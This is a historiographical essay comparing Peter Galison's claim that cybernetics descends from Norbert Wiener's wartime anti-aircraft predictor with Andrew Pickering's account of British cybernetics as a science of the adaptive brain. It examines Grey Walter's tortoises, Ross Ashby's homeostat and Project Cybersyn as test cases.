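# Andrew Pickering and Peter Galison on the wartime military origins of cybernetics

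## Galison's account: Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) and his circle named the field of cybernetics in 1947, after the Greek word for steersman. In the introduction to his book *Cybernetics* (1948), excerpted in MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011), Wiener applied the name to the entire theory of control and communication, "whether in the machine or in the animal". The field's central idea is negative feedback, in which a system uses the gap between its actual state and a target state to reduce that gap. A servomechanism is a device that corrects its own performance by negative feedback. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below the set temperature, and a powered gun mount keeps turning until the barrel points where the operator wants it.

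Historians of science disagree about how much war contributed to cybernetics. In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), Peter Galison, a historian of science and of physics at Harvard University, traced cybernetics to Wiener's attempt during the Second World War to build a machine that would help gunners shoot down aircraft. Andrew Pickering, a historian and sociologist of science at the University of Exeter, accepts that account for Wiener, but in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) he argues that British cybernetics grew mainly from brain research and psychiatry.

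Galison makes claims about both the origin of cybernetics, meaning where its people and ideas came from, and its character, meaning whether later work still shows the influence of that origin. He supports these claims with different kinds of evidence. The two questions are easily confused, but answering one does not settle the other. A technique from gunnery may lose all sign of its military origin once a physician takes it up, and a field with civilian founders may pick up military habits from whoever pays for it.

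### The prediction problem

On 20 September 1940, with the German air raids on Britain at their height, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to ask for "some corner of activity in which I may be of use". He proposed improvements to Bush's differential analyser, a mechanical computer, and repeated an earlier idea for containers of liquefied gas that would burst in the air and engulf a wide volume of sky. His main war work became the anti-aircraft predictor, a device that estimates where an aircraft will be when a shell reaches it. By November 1940 he was simulating flights on Bush's analyser, using four courses: two straight lines of different slope, a parabola, and a curve derived from a semicircle. The engineer Julian Bigelow worked with him on the predictor.

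Najafi and Galison (2003), in a magazine interview that shares the title *The Ontology of the Enemy* with the 1994 article, put the flight time of an anti-aircraft shell at up to 20 seconds. A bomber flying level at 100 metres per second covers 2,000 metres in that time, so a gunner who aims at the aircraft itself misses by two kilometres. If he aims 2,000 metres ahead of it, but the pilot begins a steady turn of 3 degrees per second as he fires, the bomber will have turned through 60 degrees by the time the shell arrives. It will be about 1,650 metres further on and 950 metres off to one side, and the shell will burst roughly a kilometre away from it. Over 2 seconds the same turn would produce a miss of only about 10 metres. The error grows roughly with the square of the flight time, which is why long-range fire was so much harder than short-range fire.

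Wiener and Bigelow thought that the irregular part of a bomber's path came from the pilot, who tries to force a slow-responding aircraft through a useful manoeuvre and pushes harder the further he has fallen short. In doing so, they wrote, he "behaves like a servo-mechanism". Wiener also believed that people under stress repeat themselves. In the laboratory, the experimenters gave operators a control stick and a target that raced across a wall, and put a lag into the stick so that hand and eye disagreed, as they do in flight. Each operator's earlier movements were a poor guide to other operators' movements but correlated strongly with the same operator's later ones, so a machine could in principle learn from the first part of a run how the rest would go.

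The machine also needed a rule for choosing among the places where the aircraft might be. Galison explains Wiener's rule with ten flight paths that coincide up to some moment and then part. For any point in space one can take the distance from that point to each of the ten aircraft two seconds later, square the ten distances and add them up. The best prediction is the point with the smallest total. In general terms, the predictor chooses p(t) so as to minimise

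E[(x(t + h) − p(t))²]

where x(t + h) is the position of the aircraft after a lead time h, p(t) is the prediction that the machine makes at time t from the path so far, and E is the average over all paths with the same statistics. Engineers still teach this criterion, under the name of minimum mean-square error, in courses such as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wiener Filtering*. The prediction itself is a weighted sum of past positions, and the weights depend on how strongly earlier and later parts of the path correlate. The rule has an awkward consequence for a gunner. If half the pilots would go 100 metres left and half 100 metres right, the best prediction lies midway between them, where there is no aircraft at all.

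Some of the mathematics predated Wiener's work on gunnery. Wiener acknowledged in *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory* that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published on the least possible error of such predictions about a year before he himself began. By Wiener's account, the military problem shaped his approach. He wanted automatic apparatus for "shooting ahead of an airplane", so he looked for a practical way to reach the minimum error, and he worked in continuous time, whereas Kolmogorov had used separate instants.

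On 1 July 1942 George Stibitz, one of the scientists cleared to see the project, watched the predictor work and wrote that its behaviour was "positively uncanny" when it predicted one second ahead. Warren Weaver, who headed research on aiming and firing guns, threatened to bring a hacksaw and look for hidden wires in the table legs. He was not yet convinced that the machine was useful, since it could predict at most two seconds ahead and gunners needed closer to 20. Wiener's confidential report that December, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), dealt particularly with large guns firing at long range, where shells spend the longest time in the air.

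Wiener listed possible reasons for the failure. The tracking data might have been bad, the machine had only 10 seconds of usable past data to work with, and the enemy could change course while the shell was in flight. He was convinced that the last mattered most. The only hope of improvement was to analyse tens or hundreds of flight tracks, which would have tied up the whole country's computing facilities, and he hesitated to recommend further research before the war was over. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, his sponsors did not renew the contract because they thought the work was not practical enough.

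On Galison's account, cybernetics begins with a weapon that never entered service. This weakens his argument less than one might expect, because Wiener was impressed by the machine's performance over one or two seconds, when it seemed to anticipate what a person was about to do.

### From the pilot to purpose in general

The gunner on the ground could not see or talk to the pilot and had only the aircraft's movements to go by. Wiener therefore treated pilot and aircraft together as a black box, a system known only by its inputs and outputs. The term came out of wartime radar work, and Galison (2001), in *Pragmatism at War*, illustrates the approach with a loudspeaker. Radio engineers replaced it on paper with a circuit that had the same relation between input and output, rather than calculating how its cardboard vibrated. Similarly, if a bomber rocked from side to side every two seconds,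 it did not matter to Wiener whether the cause was a design fault, a clumsy pilot or the wind.

Galison goes further in the Najafi and Galison interview, saying that the predictor started each run with an empty record and filled it from one particular pilot's flight, so that it learned to behave as that pilot would. This claim calls for some caution, because the evidence for individual consistency came from test subjects using a control stick, and nobody had comparable records of German aircrew under fire. Wiener also later described the problem as involving both general statistics on how aircraft fly and the immediate past of the one aircraft in view.

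Wiener then turned to the Allied gunner, who also has a delay between deciding and acting, and whose gun has a delay between command and movement. Wiener wrote that one could not remove the human element from the enemy's behaviour, so a full mathematical treatment had to put every part of the system on the same footing, either human or mechanical. Since he and Bigelow understood the mechanics better than the psychology, they looked for "a mechanical analogue of the gun pointer and the airplane pilot". Wiener had been forced to treat the enemy as a black box by distance and secrecy, but, as Galison remarks, anyone could have asked the gunner what he was thinking. The black box was now a choice of method, which Wiener could apply to anybody.

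Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, did just that. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist, then at Harvard Medical School. The three men proposed to study any object through its output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning the outside events that modify it. They left its inner structure aside. They then classified behaviour by a series of divisions:

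- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if it does not, as when somebody throws a stone.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, that is, to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. A clock fails this test, because its movement has no final condition.
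- Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback during the act. A frog strikes at a fly too fast to correct itself. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism steers by signals from its target all the way.
- Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

Predictions can be of different orders. A cat chasing a mouse needs to predict only the mouse's path, but a person throwing a stone at a moving target must, like an anti-aircraft gunner, predict the paths of both the target and the projectile.

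Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that tracks a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly, and swings in ever larger arcs until it misses the light altogether. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

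"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions the predictor, so Galison uses other documents to connect the two. Before the demonstration of July 1942, Wiener told the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that he had come to need an analysis of possible types of behaviour to design apparatus. For security reasons, he did not say what the apparatus was for. On the day of the demonstration, Stibitz noted Wiener's view that the equipment was among the closest mechanical approaches yet made to physiological behaviour. Both records are earlier than the published paper, so the connection does not depend on Wiener's later memories. Pickering accepts it too in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a short introduction to the 1943 paper. He cites Galison, calls the predictor project "not a success", and agrees that it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback. He also points to older engineering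 devices, such as the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines, and to a partly medical origin, through Rosenblueth's influence on the paper's treatment of machines, animals and humans as alike.

Wiener soon extended the programme to the mind as a whole. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring offered him a list of psychological functions, initially fourteen, for which Wiener was to supply electrical circuits with the same inputs and outputs.

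In 1950 Richard Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, objected that the definition of purpose excluded nothing. If a clock runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, he argued, one "may interpret" its behaviour as directed to that moment, and lead on the rim of a roulette wheel would make the wheel purposeful. Wiener and Rosenblueth accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful but replied that it was passive, whereas a guided missile or a predictor is active. They added that humans, "as objects of scientific enquiry", do not differ from machines. In Galison's reading, this had been a sensible way for a gun designer to look at pilots and gunners in 1941 and 1942, but by 1950 Wiener was applying it to human beings in general, without reference to the battlefield. Taylor disputes the definition, while Galison offers an account of why it seemed plausible, so one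 could accept either without the other.

### Nature as an opponent

The last extension was to the natural world, for which Wiener distinguished two devils. The Manichean devil will bluff, cheat and change his tactics to win. He is named after an ancient religion that saw the world as a battle between good and evil. The Augustinian devil, named after Saint Augustine, stands for chance and disorder and cannot change the rules. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) placed nature with the Augustinian devil. Nature resists decoding, he wrote, but shows no ingenuity in finding new ways of "jamming our communication with the outer world". A physicist can therefore take all the time he likes over an experiment, unlike a chess player, who can lose through a single mistake.

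Galison compares the Manichean devil with two other pictures of the enemy from the same war. Allied propaganda and commanders often described Japanese soldiers as vermin, while bomber crews attacked people they never saw and felt little towards. Wiener's enemy was a third kind, a rational opponent who calculates much as one does oneself. Galison finds this enemy at the root of three "Manichean sciences", each with its own wartime problem or setting. He links operations research, the mathematical study of how to run military and later industrial operations efficiently, to the hunt for German submarines; game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, to an adversary who bluffs; and cybernetics to the enemy bomber. This grouping helps explain why Wiener describes even nature, which he considers harmless and Augustinian, as an opponent the scientist has to defeat.

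Wiener's text allows a milder reading. He distinguished between the devils largely to separate the scientist from the warrior, and he warned that scientists are easily fooled in war and politics because they are used to an honest opponent. Steve Heims, a historian who wrote the introduction to the 1989 reissue of Wiener's book, granted that it uses the language of conflict and struggle, but thought Wiener came close to an ideal of collaborating with natural processes.

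### How far Galison takes the claim

Galison's account of the origin of cybernetics focuses on Wiener's vision and the devices behind it. He traces the steps Wiener took and explains why others found them natural. By the end of the war, thousands of engineers and scientists had worked with feedback and black boxes, many of them in a radar programme that cost two billion dollars, and they understood at once what Wiener was talking about. But Galison writes in the 1994 article that it would be "clearly erroneous" to see cybernetics as a set of beliefs that followed by logic. He told his interviewer in 2003 that, as a historian, he would never say that something could not have happened otherwise.

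Galison argues that the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices is "indissolubly tied to their genealogy". Governors and thermostats had existed for a long time without bringing in a cybernetic age, and in his view it took weapons to do that. He directs this argument against writers such as the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who hoped to make the cyborg, the hybrid of organism and machine, a liberating figure. He warns that anyone who takes up that figure risks reducing human capacities to tactical moves and countermoves.

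Wiener's later conduct is a difficult case for Galison. After the atomic bombings of Japan, Wiener wrote of an "acute attack of conscience", and he refused military work for the rest of his life. Galison answers that the refusal shows how closely Wiener still associated cybernetics with weapons. That is a fair description of Wiener's state of mind. But if both doing war work and giving it up count as evidence that cybernetics had a military character, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

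Galison made his largest concession in the 2003 interview with Najafi, when he was asked whether cybernetics could move away from the idea of an enemy. He agreed that it had expanded "in all sorts of ways", and cited the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used feedback to study the dynamics of society and had no interest in killing anyone with torpedoes. Galison rejected both the view that a borrower can take any element of a movement and ignore its original setting, and the view that every element carries the whole movement with it. He observed that the Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps, and that nobody endorses the camps by wearing a life jacket. But he said cybernetics is not quite like a life jacket, because those who adopt it as a model of what human beings are get "a lot more with it", including a military way of organising things and a concept of the enemy. He gives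 no test in the interview for deciding whether a particular borrowing is like the life jacket or brings such ideas with it, so one has to look at what the borrowers built and what they used it for.

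## Pickering's account: British cybernetics as a science of the brain

Pickering was a particle physicist before he turned to the history and sociology of science. In the first chapter of *The Cybernetic Brain*, he writes that most histories of cybernetics are histories of ideas, whereas he wanted to record what the field looked like "when people did it". His four main characters all worked in Britain. Grey Walter (1910–77) and Ross Ashby (1903–72) were brain researchers who took up cybernetic questions before or during the war. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a management consultant, and Gordon Pask (1928–96), who built machines for teaching and the arts, joined them in the 1950s. Pickering also gives a chapter to Gregory Bateson and the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing.

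### From a photograph to a definition

Pickering starts from what he calls the "standard origin story", in which cybernetics grew out of mathematics and engineering in American military research during the Second World War. He cites Galison's 1994 article and agrees that this describes Wiener's path well. But he then turns to a photograph from the early 1950s, first captioned "The Four Pioneers of Cybernetics", which shows Wiener, Ashby, Walter and the American brain researcher Warren McCulloch. All except Wiener spent much or all of their careers studying the human brain, often in psychiatric settings. Pickering finds this striking, and says that the distinctive object of British cybernetics was the brain.

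Pickering then distinguishes two ideas of what a brain is for. The more familiar idea is that the brain is an organ of knowledge, which stores memories and pictures of the world. Philosophers have long held this view, and from the mid-1950s artificial intelligence researchers wrote programs based on it. Ashby, however, wrote in 1948 that to a biologist "the brain is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine". It takes in information and does something about it, and its special task is to help an animal survive in situations it has never met before. Pickering calls this the adaptive brain, and he provisionally defines cybernetics as "a postwar science of the adaptive brain".

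The cyberneticians studied this brain by building machines that adapt. Pickering points out that most engineering aims at the opposite, since the best bridge just stands there whatever the weather. A thermostat, by contrast, responds to every change in temperature. He treats the servomechanism as the simplest model of the adaptive brain. Walter and Ashby built more original models. Walter's tortoises were small light-seeking robots, and Ashby's homeostat was a machine of four linked units that rewired itself at random until it was stable.

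This definition covers what the cyberneticians studied and implies no particular view of where their methods came from. Somebody could study the adaptive brain with techniques learned on gun mounts. Pickering says in the same passage that wartime work with servomechanisms led Wiener into the field. The servomechanism is therefore both the simplest model of the adaptive brain and the device with which Galison's account begins. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already applied it to both machines and patients in 1943.

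### What the photograph can prove

Four people are a small sample, and the result depends on who was in the picture. If Julian Bigelow, the engineer who worked on the predictor, had stood beside Wiener, the count would be three brain researchers to two men from gunnery. If the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth had been there instead, it would be four to one. Counting careers also leaves out what each man did between 1939 and 1945, and where he found the parts and methods for his machines.

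McCulloch presents a further difficulty, because Pickering himself describes him as the guiding spirit of cybernetics in the United States. Of the two Americans in the photograph, one was a mathematician who had worked on gunnery and the other was a brain researcher. This suggests that the military story is incomplete even for the United States. But it gives no reason to think that Britain was different, since brain research was prominent in both countries.

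Pickering offered another explanation of the national difference in an interview with Davenport (2021), in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*. He attributed the "grimness of American cybernetics" partly to an urge to be scientific, by which he meant mathematics and logic. The British, he said, were amateurs in the sense that no institution held them to account, so they could pursue all sorts of ideas. If he is right, the two countries differed because they organised research differently, and they would have differed even if Wiener had never worked on gunnery.

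The dates are better evidence for Pickering's account than the photograph is. He traces Ashby's attempts to explain the brain to the 1930s. Work already under way then cannot have originated in a predictor Wiener proposed in 1940. The war may still have changed how Ashby went about that work or what he built.

### A history of one's own choosing

Pickering writes in the book that "everyone can have their own history of cybernetics", and calls his version "very much my own history" of the British strand that interests him most. In a talk he gave shortly after the book came out, *Sketches of Another Future* (2010), he said that he had "gone native" among the cyberneticians but still wanted to tell the truth about them as best he could.

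Pickering liked these cyberneticians partly because he saw his own view of science in their work. In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) he had described science as a process in which researchers try something, meet resistance from the material world and adjust. Later he realised that the homeostat was like a small engineering model of this process. "They were me, in a sense", he said of the cyberneticians in a 2003 interview, published alongside his essay *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006). In a talk to the Cybernetics Society in Britain, *Pickering's Cybernetics* (2025), he recalled that he got no joy from reading Wiener and found McCulloch baffling, but that Ashby, Walter, Beer, Pask and later Bateson drew him in. He then looked for a common essence in their writings, which he now considers a mistake. "I made up my own story of what they had in common", he said, and the story included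 only some of their work.

A sample chosen in this way can still show that some cybernetics came out of brain research. If even one important line did, then the whole field did not come out of weapons, though Galison does not quite claim that it did. But the sample can't show how much of the field came from brain research. Anyone who wants to show that British cybernetics came mainly from there needs a list of cyberneticians that somebody else drew up for another purpose, such as a club's membership list.

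Even among Pickering's own four main characters, only Walter and Ashby directly support the claim about psychiatric origins. In *Stafford Beer*, the sixth chapter of the book, he says psychiatry was not a central concern for either Beer or Pask. Beer came to cybernetics through his work in operations research, which grew out of his time in the British Army in India, and he decided he was a cybernetician when he read Wiener's book in 1950. Still, Beer took his main model of an adaptive system from Ashby, so Pickering has good reason to place the two in one tradition.

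Jonathan Goodwin, a literary scholar who admired the book, raises a related doubt in *Is the Network a Brain?*, noting that the British tradition had relatively little influence within cybernetics. He also passes on the historian Philip Mirowski's observation that the US Office of Naval Research funded Pask for fifteen years.

Pickering could reply that he never set out to give a representative picture. He told his audience in 2010 that he was offering these projects as possible models for future practice. By 2025 he was summing up the book as a story about "unknowability", meaning that the world can always surprise us and that we have to get along with things we will never fully understand. This claim concerns the character of cybernetics, whereas the photograph and the careers in psychiatry are evidence about its origin.

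### Shock therapy and lobotomy

The University of Chicago Press presents *The Cybernetic Brain* as a corrective to the idea of cybernetics as "a grim military or industrial science of control". Pickering does not, however, describe the field's psychiatric origin as gentler. Walter and Ashby meant their machines to model both the healthy and the disordered brain. Pickering says that the disordered brain links their work directly to the "brutal approaches to psychiatry" of the 1930s to the 1950s, meaning chemical and electrical shock therapy and lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain.

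In the 2010 talk, Pickering explains how a theory of adaptation could fit such treatment. When several homeostats are connected, each can adjust to the others, or the operator can fix the settings of one so that the rest must adjust to it. Ashby thought of therapy in the second way, with the doctor standing firm while the patient changed. According to Pickering, Ashby saw war the same way, so the civilian origin of his cybernetics does not guarantee that it was peaceful.

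Pickering included Bateson and Laing partly to show that cybernetics could leave the world of electroshock behind. Laing treated psychiatrists and patients alike as people who adapt to one another, and Pickering concludes that in an important sense Laing and Bateson were "more cybernetic than Walter and Ashby". This is strange if his definition of cybernetics is only a historical description, since it makes the founders less typical of their field than people who came later. It makes more sense if Pickering is also describing what he thinks cybernetics should be. But then he can always dismiss any example of a cybernetician dominating others as not very cybernetic, which makes his claim as hard to test as Galison's.

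### What Pickering concedes about the war

Pickering had written about the war long before the book, in his article "Cyborg History and the World War II Regime," which appeared in 1995, a year after Galison's. In the 2003 interview he described an earlier project on the history of large social changes, in which the Second World War fascinated him as a time when science, technology and society changed together. So his later emphasis on hospitals and brains does not come from a lack of interest in how the war changed science.

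In his 2010 book, Pickering limits his concession about the origin of cybernetics to Wiener. He goes further in "The Birth of Cybernetics", an essay for the Santa Fe Institute Press that he finished in 2022 or later, since it cites an article from that year. The essay calls the 1943 paper on purpose "central to the foundation of cybernetics". Since he also traces that paper to the predictor, he implies that the military project contributed to the foundation of the whole field and not only to Wiener's career. This is compatible with an independent British beginning.

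Davenport asked Pickering in 2021 why people often see cybernetics as infatuated with technology, when Wiener and Beer were so critical of blind faith in it. Pickering was not sure this was entirely a misperception. The field's history includes the control engineering behind automated production and the military devices that Wiener worked on, and he called the military connection "a sort of original sin for many people". He mentioned Wiener's refusal of military work and his warnings about automation, but found it hard to think of other examples.

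In 2025 Pickering discussed Donna Haraway's view of the cyborg as both a child of the military-industrial complex and a promise of a freer future. He added in passing that the military side starts with Wiener's predictor, and said that his own approach to politics follows Haraway's. The two accounts differ most clearly over her cyborg. Galison warned against taking it up because of its military origin, while Pickering believes that people can put it to other uses.

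### The charge of domination

Critics have attacked cybernetics as a science of control since it began, and Pickering says he made a particular effort to rebut them in the book. His main reply concerns Project Cybersyn, which Beer helped to design for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. The project linked much of the country's industry by telex to one computer in Santiago. Beer based it on his Viable System Model, a five-level plan for organisations, running from production units to top management and modelled on the human nervous system.

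In February 1973 Joseph Hanlon wrote in *New Scientist* that the result was "a tool that vastly increases the power at the top". Pickering divides this criticism, and what others later added to it, into four parts. He answers them with varying success:

- **Rule by experts.** Nobody asked Chilean workers what arrangement they wanted, and Beer did not expect the basic form of the model to change once it was in place. Pickering admits that there is little to say in reply, except that experts sometimes have good solutions. He calls the fixed form a noncybernetic aspect of the design.
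- **Surveillance.** If a factory's figures stayed abnormal for an agreed time, the system automatically alerted the next level up. Beer thought of these alerts as cries for help, but a hostile management could treat them as reasons to close the plant. Pickering finds it hard to defend Beer here too.
- **Command from above.** Pickering thinks the critics misread the design. Beer wanted neighbouring levels to behave like connected homeostats, each rejecting the other's proposals until they reached a plan that both could accept.
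- **Goals.** The critic Werner Ulrich argued that the model contained no substantive goals of its own, so the people at the top would supply them. Pickering replies that Allende's government was democratically elected and that influence between levels ran both ways. He grants that Beer does not seem to have expected new goals to come from below.

His reply to the charge of command from above is the strongest, because it identifies a feature that the critics overlooked. It is also the most relevant to Galison, since two parties who keep adjusting until both are satisfied are not enemies. But Pickering reports an episode that weakens this reply. In October 1972 a truckers' strike threatened to stop the movement of goods around Chile. The government used the telex network to monitor shortages and work out how to use the remaining transport, and the strike failed. The levels did not negotiate,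 and Pickering accepts that on this occasion the system worked by surveillance and command. He writes that the mutual adjustment could easily be "switched off". In July 1973, Beer received messages from Allende's political opponents, who hoped to take over the project and run it without worker participation.

Pickering told his audience in 2010 that "both sides were right" about Cybersyn, and that he would like to remember Beer's vision of mutual adjustment as the model. That is a reasonable way to choose an example for the future, but a historian also has to consider the strike of October 1972, when the Chilean network helped the government defeat its opponents. That use is relevant under the cybernetic maxim Pickering quoted in the 2025 talk, "the purpose of a system is what it does".

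## Two test cases: Walter's tortoises and Ashby's homeostat

Walter and Ashby matter more to Pickering's argument than anyone else because both worked on the brain before the war and built a famous machine soon after it. Ashby's homeostat appeared on the front page of the *Daily Herald* in December 1948. A year later, Walter showed the press his first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie.

### Walter's career and his question about the brain

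Walter studied physiology at Cambridge and stayed to research nerves and conditioned reflexes. Around 1935 he joined the neurologist Frederick Golla at the Maudsley Hospital in London. Golla wanted to apply electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity, to clinical problems. Cooper recounts in *Dr. W. Grey Walter (cont)* that in 1936 Walter found abnormal activity in a patient who doctors thought was schizophrenic but who turned out to have a brain tumour. By 1939 the group had examined many hundreds of patients and shown that people with epilepsy have abnormal activity even between attacks. That year Golla and Walter moved to Bristol to open the Burden Neurological Institute, where Walter spent the rest of his career.

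The tortoises were a sideline for Walter. Holland notes in *The first biologically inspired robots* that all but a few of Walter's 174 publications deal with the brain's electrical activity and related technical problems. Walter built the first tortoises in a back room of his house with his wife Vivian, also an EEG researcher. He wanted to test the idea that the brain's abilities depend less on how many cells it has than on how richly they connect. He could not build a model with ten billion parts, so he started with two.

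Two elements, A and B, have seven modes of activity. Both may be inactive, A or B may be active alone, or both may be active independently. A may also drive B, B may drive A, or each may drive the other, so that the behaviour alternates. For 1,000 elements, Walter put the number of possible interconnections at about 10^300,000. This is roughly the figure if each element either drives or does not drive each of the other 999, which gives 999,000 possible links and 2^999,000 patterns.

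### How a tortoise works

The two elements were valves, or vacuum tubes, which amplify a weak current. A tortoise also had two relays (switches worked by an electric current), two motors, a photoelectric cell and a loosely hung shell that closed a contact when it touched something. A single front wheel drove and steered the tortoise, and the photocell turned with the wheel, so it always faced the direction of travel. Boden gives the motor speeds at each level of light in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*. Walter's operating notes from around 1960, which Holland prints in full, explain what happens when the shell moves.

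| Condition | Drive motor | Steering motor | What the tortoise does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Moves in loops while the photocell scans the room |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Heads for the light |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell pushed or tilted | Changes about once a second | Changes about once a second | Butts, turns and recoils until it is free |

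The valves worked in series. A moderate light produced a signal too weak to affect the first relay, but after both valves had amplified it, the signal closed the second relay and stopped the steering motor. A bright light also operated the first relay, which restarted the steering. Since brightness falls with the square of the distance, a lamp just strong enough to attract a tortoise from four feet away looks four times as bright from two feet. The tortoise therefore ran towards a lamp, turned aside when it got too close and circled round it.

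When the tortoise hit an obstacle, the contact in the shell connected the output of the second valve to the input of the first. The two valves then stopped amplifying and began to oscillate, so the tortoise could not respond to even the brightest lamp until it had freed itself.

The tortoise approached a light clumsily. Its front wheel locked at the angle it had when the photocell caught the light, so the tortoise gradually curved off course and lost sight of its goal. The photocell then swung round, usually through most of a circle, and locked again on a better heading. In his notes, Walter called the error that shrank with each correction the "aiming-error" and classed the process as negative feedback. In the scheme that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published in 1943, the tortoise belongs with the amoeba and the target-seeking torpedo, which follow signals from a source. It did not estimate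 where a moving light would be next, though making that kind of estimate was the purpose of Wiener's predictor.

### The conversation with Craik

The best evidence for a military contribution to the tortoises comes from Walter himself. In *The Living Brain* (1953) he traced the "first notion of constructing a free goal-seeking mechanism" to a wartime talk with the psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik was working for the government and wanted to use the institute's automatic analyser on some complicated curves of air gunners' aiming errors. Walter recalled that target-seeking missiles were "literally much in the air" at the time, and that both men were also thinking about scanning mechanisms. He said the two ideas had combined into the plan for a simple mechanical animal long before he turned his study into a workshop.

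Cooper dates the analyser to 1943, and Craik died in a road accident on the last day of the war in Europe. The talk therefore probably took place between 1943 and May 1945, at least three years before Walter built a tortoise.

Walter's own war work also brought him near Wiener's problem. According to Holland, it included the development of radar and "the use of humans in control loops", which fairly describes a gunner on a powered mount. *The Ratio Club*, by Husbands and Holland, also lists him among the biologists and engineers who worked on radar, whom Winston Churchill called "wizards". Cooper's short biography mentions only service in the Home Guard, though that omission doesn't refute the other accounts. But Holland gives this work a single sentence and doesn't say what Walter designed or for how long, so it supports few conclusions. The Craik conversation is more useful, because Walter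 connected it to the tortoises himself.

Still, there are reasons not to rely on that passage alone. Walter's son Nicolas said that Walter's father wrote *The Living Brain* from Walter's notes and conversation, so the wording may not be Walter's. Walter also explained the tortoise differently in a later article on cybernetics. As a physiologist, he assumed that bodily mechanisms could account for all behaviour, and he had trouble deciding how complex the basic mechanism must be. He wrote that physiologists had long known feedback as reflex action, and that if engineers found it new, this only showed how young engineering was.

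Scanning, too, was partly an idea about the brain. Boden reports that during the same visit Craik suggested that a scanner in the cortex might produce the EEG. Walter later modelled this with the rotating photocell, which stopped when it found a light. The idea of a machine that followed lights also predated the war. At a radio exhibition in Paris in 1929, visitors could use an electric torch to lead a French mechanical dog called Philidog, which barked if they held the torch too close to its nose.

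These accounts of the tortoise's origin can be reconciled. Walter took his question from physiology and at least part of his answer from a conversation about gunners and missiles. The tortoise therefore had a closer tie to military work than one would expect from Pickering's contrast between Wiener and the brain researchers, though the tie falls short of descent from Wiener's predictor.

Walter's opinion of Wiener is often cited as evidence that British cybernetics was independent of him. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, say the two men first met when Walter visited the United States in 1946. After Wiener came to Bristol the following year, Walter wrote to the physiologist Lord Adrian that Wiener's group thought on much the same lines as Craik, "but with much less sparkle and humour". Walter clearly didn't regard Wiener as his teacher. But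 Craik, whom he preferred, had also been studying how gunners miss, so British cybernetics could be independent of Wiener and still owe something to gunnery.

### What the tortoises were like

If the tortoise's origin was partly military, Galison's argument about character suggests looking for an enemy in its behaviour, but there is none. The tortoise doesn't try to outguess anything, and it turns away from its target at close range, which would be a serious fault in a missile. Boden reports Walter's remark that his machines could be adapted into "a better 'self-directing missile'". Walter evidently saw the resemblance, but a possible use for the machine is weak evidence of why he built it.

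Walter's next machine, the "conditioned reflex analogue" (CORA) of 1950, had even less to do with gunnery. It was a circuit that learned to associate two stimuli. If a whistle repeatedly sounded just before a flash of light, a tortoise connected to CORA would come to the whistle even without the light. Walter modeled CORA on Ivan Pavlov's work on dogs, which had interested him since he studied conditioning with a group of Pavlov's students in his youth.

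Walter also enjoyed being surprised by his machines, which fits Pickering's later summary of cybernetics as a story about unknowability. To help him find faults, he had fitted a small lamp that lit when the steering motor was running. One evening a tortoise wandered into the hall and began "dancing and squealing" in front of a mirror. The lamp's reflection stopped the steering motor, which turned the lamp off. Once the light had gone, the motor and the lamp came on again. Walter admitted he might have foreseen this if he had thought more clearly. He compared the dance to self-recognition in an animal.

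Holland is more careful about what the tortoises did. In the photograph that seems to show the mirror dance, the tortoise carries a candle on its back to trace its path, and the candle is far brighter than the lamp. He thinks the track shows a tortoise approaching a reflected light, bumping into the glass and backing off. He also concludes that somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering in the BBC newsreel where she runs straight home to her hutch. The basic responses to light and touch are well documented, but the main evidence for self-recognition is Walter's own account.

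### Ashby's work before the homeostat

Ashby's case is simpler because he published early. He qualified in medicine in 1928 and spent the next three decades working in and around mental hospitals. In the 1930s he measured the brains of patients with learning disabilities, and he wrote his 1935 Cambridge thesis on the thickness of their cerebral cortex. From 1936 he was a research pathologist at St Andrew's Hospital in Northampton. In 1947, after two years in India with the Royal Army Medical Corps, he became director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. In 1959 he took over the Burden Neurological Institute, briefly becoming Walter's boss, which Pickering says strained their relationship. He then moved to the University of Illinois.

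Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists a 1931 paper by Ashby on the function of the cortex and a 1933 paper on the physiological basis of neurosis. "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium" followed in the *Journal of Mental Science* in 1940. Wiener began work on the predictor only that autumn, and in secret, so Ashby cannot have taken the paper's idea from it. Ashby published "The Physical Origin of Adaptation by Trial and Error" in 1945 and a series of papers on stability in 1946 and 1947, so most of the theory was in print before he had a machine to show.

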